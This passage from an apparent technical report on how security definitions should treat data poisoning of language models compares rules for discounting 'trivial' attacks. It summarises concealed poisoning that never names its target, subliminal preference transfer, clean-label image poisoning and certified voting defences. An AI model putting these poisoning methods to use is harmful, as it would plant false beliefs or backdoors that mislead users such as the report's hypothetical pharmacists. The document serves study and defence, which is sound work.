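| An adversary rewrote the corpus in every round | Rejects | True | The adversary loses at line 15 |
| The system made an honest error | Rejects | False | The adversary wins, but the baseline allows for such errors |
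| An adversary who could question the model, but not alter its training, found a prompt that brings out the claim | Rejects | False | The adversary wins, and the win counts |

The developer's answer about elephants differs from the adversary's in whose purpose it serves. This distinction suits a children's storytelling app, where "yes" may be the right answer. It is harder to reconcile with the paper's remark that a wrong sum could harm a student who believes it, because a developer could define φ so that the wrong sum counts as valid.

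It also means that a true answer can count as an attack. If the developer's φ requires elephants to fly, then "No, elephants cannot fly" is an invalid result. An outsider who slipped accurate text about elephants into the corpus would be the adversary, and if that outsider had rewritten the corpus in every round, the win would be trivial by the same reasoning.

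## Which planted answers should count as trivial

Villa and colleagues did not specify ψ, the test for trivial wins in their definition. Until someone does, nobody can say which poisoned models would fail the definition. The five candidate rules below are original to this report.

ψ applies only after φ has rejected the model's answer, so each rule starts from an attack that has worked. "Added text" means anything in the adversary's corpora that is not in the honest ones. The win is trivial if:

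1. Copy rule: the added text contains the answer. The two must share a run of at least n words, and the designer fixes n in advance.
2. Implication rule: somebody who believed all the added text would conclude that the answer is true.
3. Comparison rule: the same system, trained on the honest corpora, would have answered the same prompt correctly.
4. No-escape rule: every complete system trained on the adversary's corpora would have failed on that prompt with probability at least p.
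5. Dose rule: the adversary wrote more than a set share of the text on the question. The verdicts below use a limit of one half.

Even in the elephant example, if the model answers only "Yes", somebody must combine the prompt and the answer into the statement "elephants can fly" before applying the copy rule, because the word "Yes" appears in almost any text.

The no-escape rule adapts Rogaway and Zhang's principle that a win shouldn't count if every working system would allow it. The rule requires the stronger kind of completeness, which excludes systems that have the truth about elephants built in.

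### The cases

Any acceptable rule should discount the original attack, in which the adversary rewrites every corpus to describe a world where elephants fly. Four variations are harder:

- Reworded rewrite: the adversary does the same, but no page contains the words "elephants can fly". The pages say that the largest land animals take to the air.
- One false sentence: the adversary adds "Elephants can fly" once and leaves thousands of honest pages about elephants in place.
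- False premises: some planted pages say that elephants belong to a group called the aerotheres, and others say that all aerotheres can fly. No page draws the conclusion, and the honest pages remain.
- Obscure fact: 250 planted pages give a false founding date for a village football club, and three honest pages give the true one.

Villa and colleagues describe another case, in which an attacker adds bomb-making instructions to web pages about a typical Swiss dish. The corpus includes the altered pages instead of the originals, and a user who asks for the recipe gets the bomb instructions. Villa and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it works more like an implanted false fact, because the name of the dish is the topic of the question and anyone who wants to cook it will ask. φ rejects the answer because it is harmful.

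### Poison that never mentions its target

A developer who finds that a model produces negative text about the iPhone would probably search its training data for the word "iPhone". In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration that such a search can miss every planted sentence. They started with planted sentences that contained a chosen phrase. A program then replaced words one at a time, estimating how each change would affect the trained model, until no part of the phrase remained.

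The first attack targeted a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Adding 50 planted sentences that didn't contain the title "James Bond: No Time to Die" to 67,439 training examples made the classifier label 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. When the planted sentences contained the title, it mislabeled all of them. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Another attack targeted a small language model fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments. Adding 150 planted sentences, including one that complained about phones called the "Microsoft iPad", made nearly 20% of the model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" negative.

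*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of attack to pretraining and presents it as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, and publishes neither. A program then writes poisoned passages that share no run of tokens with the secret but push a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would.

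The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which about 0.003% were poisoned. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the poison would pass for any one token with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, and for a whole five-token response with probability about 10⁻¹⁷. With four such secrets, the probability of the largest model's score arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

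That number shows how certain the owner can be that the model trained on the poison. It does not measure how often the model gives the secret response, because a token can be among the top 20 without being the one the model writes. With five-token responses, the share of secret tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures. The poison was gibberish, and either of the two simple filters the researchers tried could have removed it.

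Subliminal learning hides the target even better. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their experiment. Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often acquired the same preference. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

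Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When they asked a student model about its favourite animal, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 0.9% under a different one.

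Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirm part of this and dispute the rest. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its parameters. But training all the parameters also passed on the preference when there were far more lists, so the effect is not limited to LoRA.

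None of these experiments taught a model a false claim like the one about elephants. They changed a tone, a meaningless string and a preference. They are evidence that training text can have effects nobody would find by reading it, but not that hidden poison can implant any fact an attacker chooses.

### The verdicts

In the table, "counts" means the win counts against the system. "Concealed poison" covers the attacks by Wallace and colleagues and by Bouaziz and colleagues.

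| Case | Copy | Implication | Comparison | No-escape | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial |
| Reworded rewrite | Counts | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial |
| One false sentence | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial | Counts | Counts |
| False premises | Counts | Trivial | Trivial | Counts | Counts |
| Obscure fact | Trivial | Trivial | Counts | Trivial | Trivial |
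| Swiss recipe | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial | Counts | Trivial |
| Concealed poison | Counts | Counts | Trivial | Counts | Counts |
| Subliminal learning | Counts | Counts | Trivial | Counts | Counts |
| False page read at answer time | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The no-escape column is the natural standard for judging the other columns because it follows the cryptographic principle. Of the eight cases that involve training, the dose rule matches it in seven, the copy and implication rules in five each, and the comparison rule in two. A different choice of cases would change these counts.

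### Escaping the copy rule

The two rewrites do the same harm, but the copy rule counts one as trivial and the other as a real break. An adversary can therefore turn a trivial win into a real one by rewording its pages, so every complete system would count as insecure.

Choosing a smaller n does not fix this. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, studied the same kind of test, which developers use to decide whether a text was in a model's training data. They pretrained models, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the corpus, and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the passages, because near-copies remained. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared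 as few as five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed about 1%. Many of the passages they could still complete were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Liu and colleagues then tried to beat the test. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, such as part of a newspaper article, and fine-tuned models on scrambled versions that shared no long run of tokens with the original. A model with only 500 million parameters reproduced one text exactly, even though a random half of the tokens in each training copy were wrong. Planting a false claim is easier, because the model can express the claim in any words.

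The copy rule also excludes some attacks that should count as wins. A model that believed any sentence it had read once would be a terrible product, but making it believe one planted false sentence would count as trivial under the rule. So would teaching a model that elephants can fly by planting a page that calls the idea a myth, because that page still contains the words "elephants can fly".

### What added text implies

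The implication rule treats the two rewrites alike, and it also covers false premises. But a model may not draw the unstated conclusion. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four chatbots on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, never in the same document as the fact it connected to. The researchers then asked the chatbots where Russ's spouse was born.

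The models knew both facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 worked examples of such questions about other people. They usually answered correctly when they could reason in writing first. They could also answer immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same document, or if one of them was a real fact from pretraining.

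Planted premises are therefore more dangerous in a chatbot that reasons before it answers, and they may become more dangerous as models improve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts. It could combine two facts only if the second belonged to a group of facts that had already appeared in combinations during training. A model that passed the text through the same layers twice did not have this limit. The original model would have resisted some planted premises only because it was bad at reasoning, so that resistance is not evidence of security.

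The more serious problem for the implication rule is how much background knowledge to allow. An adversary could plant the claim that every animal with a trunk can fly and rely on honest pages for the fact that elephants have trunks. The planted text alone doesn't imply that elephants can fly, so the win wouldn't count as trivial. If the rule also used the honest corpus as background, this win would be trivial, but so would every other wrong answer. The planted claim contradicts the honest text, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The rule would need to specify which honest statements a believer in the planted text should give up, and there is no agreed method for that.

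Readers also disagree about what a text conveys. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, which is related to subliminal learning. A teacher model that favours some target answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes answers that mention the target. The filter includes a language model that is given the target and checks for subtle hints of it. Later studies found that people and models could often still identify the preference from the answers that passed the filter.

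Logit-linear selection, another related method, passes on a bias by picking examples from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers. It adds no new text, so neither the copy rule nor the implication rule can make the win trivial.

### Why comparison excuses everything

Researchers measure poisoning by comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one, so the comparison rule sounds reasonable. But it discounts exactly the failures that the poison caused. For an adversary whose only power is to change the corpora, it makes every complete system secure:

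1. The adversary wins only if the poisoned model's answer is invalid and the win is not trivial. Under this rule, an unpoisoned model's answer to the same prompt must then be invalid as well.
2. The adversary never sees a model, so it could have chosen its prompt by reading the source alone. Completeness covers every prompt chosen in that way.
3. A p-complete system trained on honest data fails on such a prompt with probability at most 1 − p.
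4. The adversary therefore wins with probability at most 1 − p, and its advantage is at most (1 − p) − (1 − p) = 0.

This holds for the flying elephants and for a backdoor that turns every answer into gibberish. The only wins that still count are those where the system would have failed anyway, as with the football club, since a clean model probably wouldn't know its founding date either. Reversing the rule, so that a win counts only if the unpoisoned model would have been right, would isolate the damage the poison does, but it would also count the whole rewrite, which no system can resist.

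### The rule that nobody can compute

The no-escape rule classifies planted answers sensibly because it covers all complete systems, but this also means nobody can run it, since a program would have to examine every possible way of learning. A more practical version is to check whether an honest developer could have collected the adversary's corpus in some world where the planted answer is right. If so, a complete system must give that answer. This check works for swapped labels on pictures of cats and dogs, where there are only two worlds to consider, but nobody can list the possible worlds for the web or say what their web pages would look like.

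Rogaway wanted the test for a trivial win to be quick to compute from the record of the game, and the no-escape rule falls far short of that. But a researcher could still use the rule in a proof about a simplified system, just as Villa and colleagues prove theorems with φ, which also cannot be written as a program.

If one complete system resists the attack, that is also enough to show that the win is not trivial, so the rule does not discount it. Feng and colleagues' two student models come close to showing this. They trained on the same number lists, but one named the cat 87% of the time and the other 3%, so the failure depended on a choice the developer made. (The preference would be a failure only if φ rejected it, as it might for a chatbot that is supposed to have no favourites.) The filters that caught Bouaziz and colleagues' gibberish are similar evidence, provided the developer makes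 them part of LEARN, since filtering before LEARN is not part of the game.

Under the rule that comes from φ, the game does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, because φ gives only a yes or a no. The Swiss recipe shows this limit. If the altered pages still contain the recipe, a good system could give it and leave out the bomb, so the attack is a real break. If the attacker replaced the recipe completely, no system could learn it from the corpus. φ would reject a refusal as useless and a made-up recipe as wrong, so every system would fail, and the win would be trivial even against a system that gave out bomb instructions.

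### Choosing a limit on the dose

The dose rule comes closest to the no-escape rule, and applying it only requires counting pages once somebody has decided which ones concern the question. The rationale is that a system cannot be expected to find the truth when an adversary has written most of the evidence. But Churina and colleagues' measurements suggest no natural cut-off. With a limit of one half, a system would count as insecure if it failed when the adversary had written 49% of the pages, but not if it failed only at 51%.

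The choice of unit matters even more. If the limit were 1% of all the text in a round of training, the 250 pages about the football club would be far below it, so that win would count as nontrivial, although hardly any system could resist it. The Swiss recipe would also count as nontrivial. Subliminal learning would become trivial because the adversary wrote all of the student's fine-tuning data, even though nobody could have spotted the preference by reading it.

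Any limit stated as a share of the training data may be wrong for concealed poison. Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison at 150,000 tokens while enlarging the corpus from 5 to 20 billion tokens, so its share fell from 0.003% to 0.00075%. The proportion of secret tokens in the model's top 20 predictions fell only from 25% to 20%. They used a single secret for this test, and the scores were lower than in their main experiment. A limit between those two shares would make the same attack trivial on the smaller corpus but not on the larger one.

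A designer could avoid choosing a limit by reporting the adversary's advantage at several doses. One system might resist the attack until 30% of the text on a question is false, and another until 60%. The dose would then be specified as one of the adversary's powers, and ψ would not need to exclude as many cases.

### How image researchers dealt with mislabelling

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers met the same problem years earlier and restricted the attacker. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the labels can easily make a classifier mistake a particular picture of a fish for a dog. The attacker adds that picture to the training data with the label "dog", and the classifier memorises it. They therefore require clean labels, meaning that the attacker may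 add pictures but an honest expert labels them by what they show. They also removed pictures that appeared in both the training and test data, because an attacker could use such a duplicate to make the poisoning "trivial".

Their attack starts with an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and a picture of a fish, t, that the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. A program looks for an altered picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

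‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f turns a picture into the numbers a trained network uses to represent it. The first term makes x resemble the fish to the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog to a person. The number β sets the balance between them. The expert correctly labels x "dog". Training on that label shifts the network's boundary between dogs and fish, and the fish t ends up on the dog side.

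When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network on one poisoned picture and 1,800 clean ones, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. They attribute this partly to the small training set, which the layer could memorise completely. When they retrained every layer of another network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded up to 60% of the time. Under the same rule, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports success rates above 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned and no direct access to the victim's network. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first success against networks trained from scratch.

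The equivalent rule for language models would require every planted sentence to be true and harmless. It would exclude the flying elephants, the false premises and the Swiss recipe. It would still allow lists of numbers and the drug manufacturer's accurate pages about only its three favourable trials. An attacker could not get around this rule by rewording a lie, as they could with the copy rule.

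But the reason for the rule is weaker for text. One mislabelled copy of a picture almost guarantees the result, whereas one false sentence among thousands of true ones usually fails, and the developer would want to know if it succeeded. The rule also assumes that an expert checks the labels, which can be true of image datasets. A web page has no separate label to check, and nobody verifies billions of pages before a model trains on them. Barring false sentences would therefore assume a protection that developers of language models do not have.

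### The same page at answer time

All five rules count a win when the chatbot reads the false page only while answering. The adversary has not changed the training data, so ψ is false and the decision depends on φ, which takes the page as part of the context. "It says that elephants can fly" is a valid answer if the user asks what the page claims, but "Yes" is not valid if the user asks whether elephants can fly.

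The same false page can therefore give the adversary a trivial win if a developer trains on it, but a win that counts if a chatbot fetches it. This difference is arguably justified, because a chatbot whose training data wasn't poisoned has some ability to recognise a false page.

However, the win that counts gives the adversary no advantage. Villa and colleagues note that their completeness game is the security game with an adversary that can only choose the context. An adversary that can supply a page but cannot question or examine the model therefore does no better than completeness already allows. If the best such page fools a chatbot 60% of the time, then p is at most 0.40, the baseline is at least 0.60, and the adversary's advantage is at most 0.60 − 0.60 = 0.

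Being gullible about fetched pages even makes a system look safer against poisoning. Without ψ, an adversary that makes a model fail 98% of the time has an advantage of 0.93 if p is 0.95, but only 0.38 if p is 0.40.

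## Whether the exclusion leaves out the real danger

An adversary that can rewrite every corpus beats every complete system. Any exclusion rule ψ that lets a good system pass must therefore not count some wins in which a user gets a false answer. Whether that is wise depends on who relies on the result and what they think it means.

### The case for leaving planted answers out

If every system fails a test, the test cannot help anyone choose between them. It is also misleading if it gives the more accurate classifier the worse score, as in the cat-and-dog setting.

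The exclusion also leaves the problem to the people best placed to deal with it. A training program that receives a consistent set of false pages has nothing to compare them with, but the person who assembled the corpus can look up where a page came from, check it against a reference work or drop a supplier. Similarly, cryptographers' definitions of encryption assume that users keep their keys secret, and a stolen key doesn't mean the cipher is broken. Villa and colleagues already apply this reasoning to private data. In one of their remedies, developers remove the data before training so that the model cannot leak it.

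This argument holds only if the checking works. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. They then tried to find the poison with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge, and even the best method missed most of it. The poisoned examples were meant for a different attack, extracting other contributors' data, but a false sentence in good English would probably be no easier for an anomaly detector to catch.

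### The case against

Planting a falsehood takes little skill, because the adversary needs no access to the model and no knowledge of how it works. Slocum and colleagues' documents cost about $80 per claim. Getting text into a corpus is harder than writing it, but the same pages can reach every developer who crawls them.

Tricking a finished chatbot with a prompt is often even easier than poisoning its training data. But usually only the person who wrote the prompt sees the bad answer, whereas a planted claim reaches people who asked an ordinary question and have no reason to be suspicious. A definition that counts the trick but excludes the planted claim may therefore leave out the attack that harms more people.

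The wording makes this worse, because people will shorten the property's full name, "ε-ATK-ψ-secure", to "secure". Villa and colleagues also list protection against data poisoning as part of integrity, one of the three goals they want their game to capture. A buyer who read that passage but not ψ, the only place the exception appears, would reasonably expect a secure system to resist poisoned training data.

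Security guarantees always have conditions, such as keeping an encryption key secret. Someone who buys encryption software can follow that instruction, but a chatbot's buyer can't guard training data they have never seen.

### A hospital buys a certified model

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot for its pharmacists because it is certified under this definition. Nobody can compute φ in general, so the certificate would have to come from a proof about a simplified system or from experts who judged a sample of answers. An outsider has planted 250 pages in the training corpus claiming that a rarely used antibiotic is safe to take with a common blood thinner, while three honest pages warn that the combination is dangerous. When a pharmacist asks about the combination, the chatbot says it is safe. If ψ cancels wins in which planted text dominates the subject, the certificate remains valid despite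 this answer.

The developer can defend this by pointing out that almost any model trained on those pages would have made the same mistake, so refusing the certificate would only have left the hospital to choose among uncertified chatbots with the same fault. The certificate still has some value because it covers attacks such as a visitor typing strange prompts into the chatbot to get dangerous advice.

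The hospital, though, wanted to know whether its pharmacists could rely on the answers. Suppose the numbers were reversed, with 3,000 honest pages and one planted page. A chatbot that still gave the false answer would be a bad product, and a competitor's might well have answered correctly. If ψ excludes every win by an adversary that can alter the training data, the chatbot gets the same certificate in both cases. The hospital could add a filter like the one Alber and colleagues proposed, but it would catch the error only if its database listed the interaction.

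What would help the hospital most is a number: how many planted pages would it take to change this answer?

### Limiting the adversary instead

A definition can provide such a number if it limits the adversary and counts every win. For example, it could let the adversary insert or delete at most r training items. The adversary then can't rewrite the whole corpus, so no inevitable win remains for ψ to cancel, and a system can score better by withstanding a larger r.

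Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a training method that comes with a guarantee of this kind. It works for classifiers and has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training item to one of k parts, using only the content of the item.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. To classify something new, all k models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

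Because a hash function assigns items to parts, inserting or deleting one item changes only one part and can therefore change the vote of only one model. If the developer instead dealt items into the parts in turn, one item inserted at the beginning would move every later item into a different part.

Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 for the leading answer, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other answers. The adversary does best by switching votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

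| Items inserted | Votes for the leader | Votes for the runner-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | Leader wins |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | Leader wins |
| 24 | 46 | 44 | Leader wins |
| 25 | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| 26 | 44 | 46 | Runner-up wins |

The original answer is certain to survive (70 − 20) ÷ 2 = 25 insertions or deletions if ties go to the leader, and 24 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The answer is therefore safe against 12 alterations.

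The calculation assumes the worst case, in which each poisoned item gives the adversary complete control of one model. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the items contain, including concealed poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting defences also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The training data does not have to be clean at the start either. If up to 24 of the items were planted, the vote still gives the answer it would have given without them. That answer may be wrong, because the vote guarantees only that it does not depend on a few items.

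Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
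| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Vote right on under half the images |

A vote among k models can never withstand more than k/2 changes, so guaranteeing resistance to many changes requires splitting the training data into many parts. Each model then has less to learn from, which reduces accuracy slightly for digits and severely for photographs. Even nine changes are only 0.018% of the photograph training set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a refinement called Finite Aggregation, which gets better guarantees by using each item to train more than one model.

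### From labels to sentences

Few developers would want to train a chatbot this way. Splitting K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens into 100 parts would leave 151 billion for each model, and every question would need answers from all 100. Obscure facts would be the hardest to learn. If only three pages warn about the antibiotic, at most three of the 100 models would see the warning in training, and the rest would have to answer without it.

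The proof also relies on features of classification that text generation does not share. Fendley and colleagues observe that defences built for classification often do not suit language models, which can go wrong in many more ways. A digit classifier chooses among ten labels, but 100 chatbots may give the same correct answer in 100 different wordings, so that each wording gets only one vote. Each word a model generates also depends on the words before it. A guarantee about the tenth word that assumes the first nine stay the same does not hold if the adversary can change the third.

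In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the vote to text. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that the adversary cannot change the output at all, from validity, a guarantee that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models continue "Elephants can", with 40 votes for "walk", 38 for "swim", 20 for "run" and 2 for "fly". Two poisoned items could put "swim" ahead of "walk", so the answer is very unstable, but "swim" is also true. The relevant number for a planted falsehood is the 26 votes that the adversary would have to take from "walk" and "swim" to put "fly" ahead of everything else.

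For longer outputs, the models can vote on each token before generating the next, or vote on whole phrases. Voting token by token is slow, and voting on long phrases splits the votes among different wordings.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The copies' vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay but would need far more hardware.

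Voting did better against an actual attack than the proof guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset and compared one model trained on all of it with a vote among 20 models. In the worst case for the single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and the vote cut this to 5.7%. With 20 models, the proof covers at most ten changes, far fewer than the attack made.

They also calculate a guarantee for a set of 100 prompts, against an adversary that has to divide its budget among them. With nine changed examples, this raised the share of prompts with a certified first token from 55% to 99% for one model. Someone who plants a single false claim about a drug can use the whole budget on that claim, so the 55% figure is the relevant one for the hospital.

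None of these guarantees covers pretraining data. The 500 copies that vote all start from the same pretrained model, so a falsehood planted in its corpus would reach every copy. If a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on records from many clinics, the method could protect it against poisoned records, but not against poisoned web pages that the developer crawled years earlier for pretraining.

### Attacks on one known question

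A better method than voting might exist. Learning theorists have asked how well any method could do against an adversary that wants a particular question answered wrongly. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data. The applicant cares about only one decision, and the learner does not know which one.

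Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that any classification task a program can learn from clean data is still learnable if the adversary's budget grows more slowly than the training set. They also proved that if the budget grows in proportion to the training set, the adversary can push the error rate towards 100% on some tasks.

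One of their proofs uses a very simple learner. It has m items, of which b may be poisoned, and it trains on a random sample of √(m/b) of them. The chance that the sample contains any poison is at most

√(m/b) × b/m = √(b/m)

The table shows what happens if the adversary's budget is the square root of the size of the training set.

| Training items | Poisoned items | Size of the sample | Chance of any poison in it, at most |
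|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

As the training set grows, the learner's sample gets larger and its risk falls. If the adversary instead always poisons 1% of the items, the sample stays at ten and the risk at 10%, no matter how large the training set is. This learner works only if the adversary cannot predict the sample. Gao and colleagues use a majority vote, inspired by Levine and Feizi, to defend against an adversary that can predict it.

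A poisoning budget that stays fixed as the corpus grows is even easier to withstand. If these results carry over to text, which nobody has proved, some way of training on a very large corpus should resist the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. Their success would then show a weakness in ordinary training methods, and ψ should not exclude it as a trivial win. But the theorem guarantees correct answers only to most questions, and an adversary would look for questions that the guarantee does not cover.

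Hanneke and colleagues worked out the best possible result when the adversary controls a fixed share η of the data. If some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error rate any learner can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

error ≈ d × η

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the rules under consideration allow every possible combination of yes and no answers. It is small when the answers to a few questions settle the rest. With d = 5 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the error is around 0.5%. A model that has to learn 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts has a d of at least 1,000, and with the same share of poison the formula gives an error of 100%, which is no guarantee.

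Real text also contains honest disagreement, so often no rule fits it perfectly. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that the extra error caused by poison then grows roughly as √(d × η), provided that the learner makes some random choices. Their proof uses d biased coins. The learner sees many tosses and has to predict one more toss of a particular coin, and the adversary knows which coin it is. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common coins (d = 1,000) and the adversary can alter 0.01% of all the tosses (η = 0.0001). By targeting one coin, it can alter 10% of that coin's tosses. The formula gives an extra error of √0.1, or about 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for the noise-free formula (again ignoring constants).

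The coin example also shows a limit of the theory. Chornomaz and colleagues had to choose the biases at random, because otherwise a learner might infer the target coin's bias from the others. Facts about elephants allow this kind of inference, since an elephant's weight is evidence about whether it can fly. Claims with few connections to other facts, such as a founding date, are more like the coins.

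### Rare facts and the lethal dose

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a formula for a single question. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean items, drawn at random from the whole training distribution, to answer the question correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of N items, no defence can withstand more than about

N ÷ n

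poisoned items, up to a constant factor. The more data a correct answer requires, the less poison it takes to overturn it. The reason is that N/n poisoned items in the training set put an average of one in every n.

The number n counts all the training examples a learner draws, not just those that contain the fact. In an invented example, a model can learn a founding date from a single page, but only three pages in a billion contain the date and no other text bears on the question. A learner drawing pages at random would then need about 333 million to come across one with the date.

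| | Famous fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the corpus (N) | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Pages that state the fact | 1 million | 3 |
| Random pages needed to find one (n) | 1,000 | 333 million |
| Planted pages that some defence might withstand (N ÷ n) | About 1 million | About 3 |

Wang and colleagues proved the formula for a few simple kinds of problem. One of them, which they call instance memorization, is very similar to the table because each question has its own answer, and no answer helps with any other. They assume that if someone swaps two labels for a question throughout the training data, the learner's answers swap too. Villa and colleagues made a similar assumption in their proof about cats and dogs. The formula is still a conjecture outside these cases.

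If it is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split the N items into N/n parts, each just large enough to teach a model the answer, and the adversary must spoil a fixed fraction of the parts. A learner that needs less data allows more parts, so the adversary must spoil more of them. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically varied copies of the images. Without losing accuracy, they roughly doubled the number of changes the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a set of German traffic signs.

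The conjecture also suggests where a rule based on dose should draw the line between trivial and real wins, which would otherwise be an arbitrary choice. Above roughly N/n planted items, every system fails and the win is trivial, but with fewer, some system could have resisted, so the win should count. The line would be different for every question, and nobody knows how to measure n for a question about real web text. Still, the conjecture explains why both sides of the argument about the hospital seem right. With only three honest pages about the antibiotic, no training method could have resisted 250 planted ones. The developer is therefore least to blame on obscure questions, which are also the ones a pharmacist is most likely to need help with. Better training can do little for such questions, so protection has to come from checking the data or consulting a trusted reference when someone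 asks.

### Drawing the target at random

A game can also rule out a trivial win through the order of its moves. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, did this for backdoors. Their attacker rewrites a program directly, without poisoning any data:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f that answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
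2. The game draws one input at random from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

If the attacker knew the trigger before step 1, it could win trivially. Suppose each allowed function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. The attacker picks an original function f that returns 1 on the trigger, and a "backdoored" version that returns 1 on some other input. A defender given the backdoored version and the trigger sees an allowed function return 0, which is what it would almost always see if there were no backdoor, so it can do no better than guess. Drawing the trigger after the attacker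 has committed to f prevents this, so the game doesn't need a triviality predicate.

With unlimited computing time, the best defender fails with probability about ε times the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove this by adapting Hanneke and colleagues' voting method. A defender with realistic computing time may do much worse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender works for every program of reasonable size.

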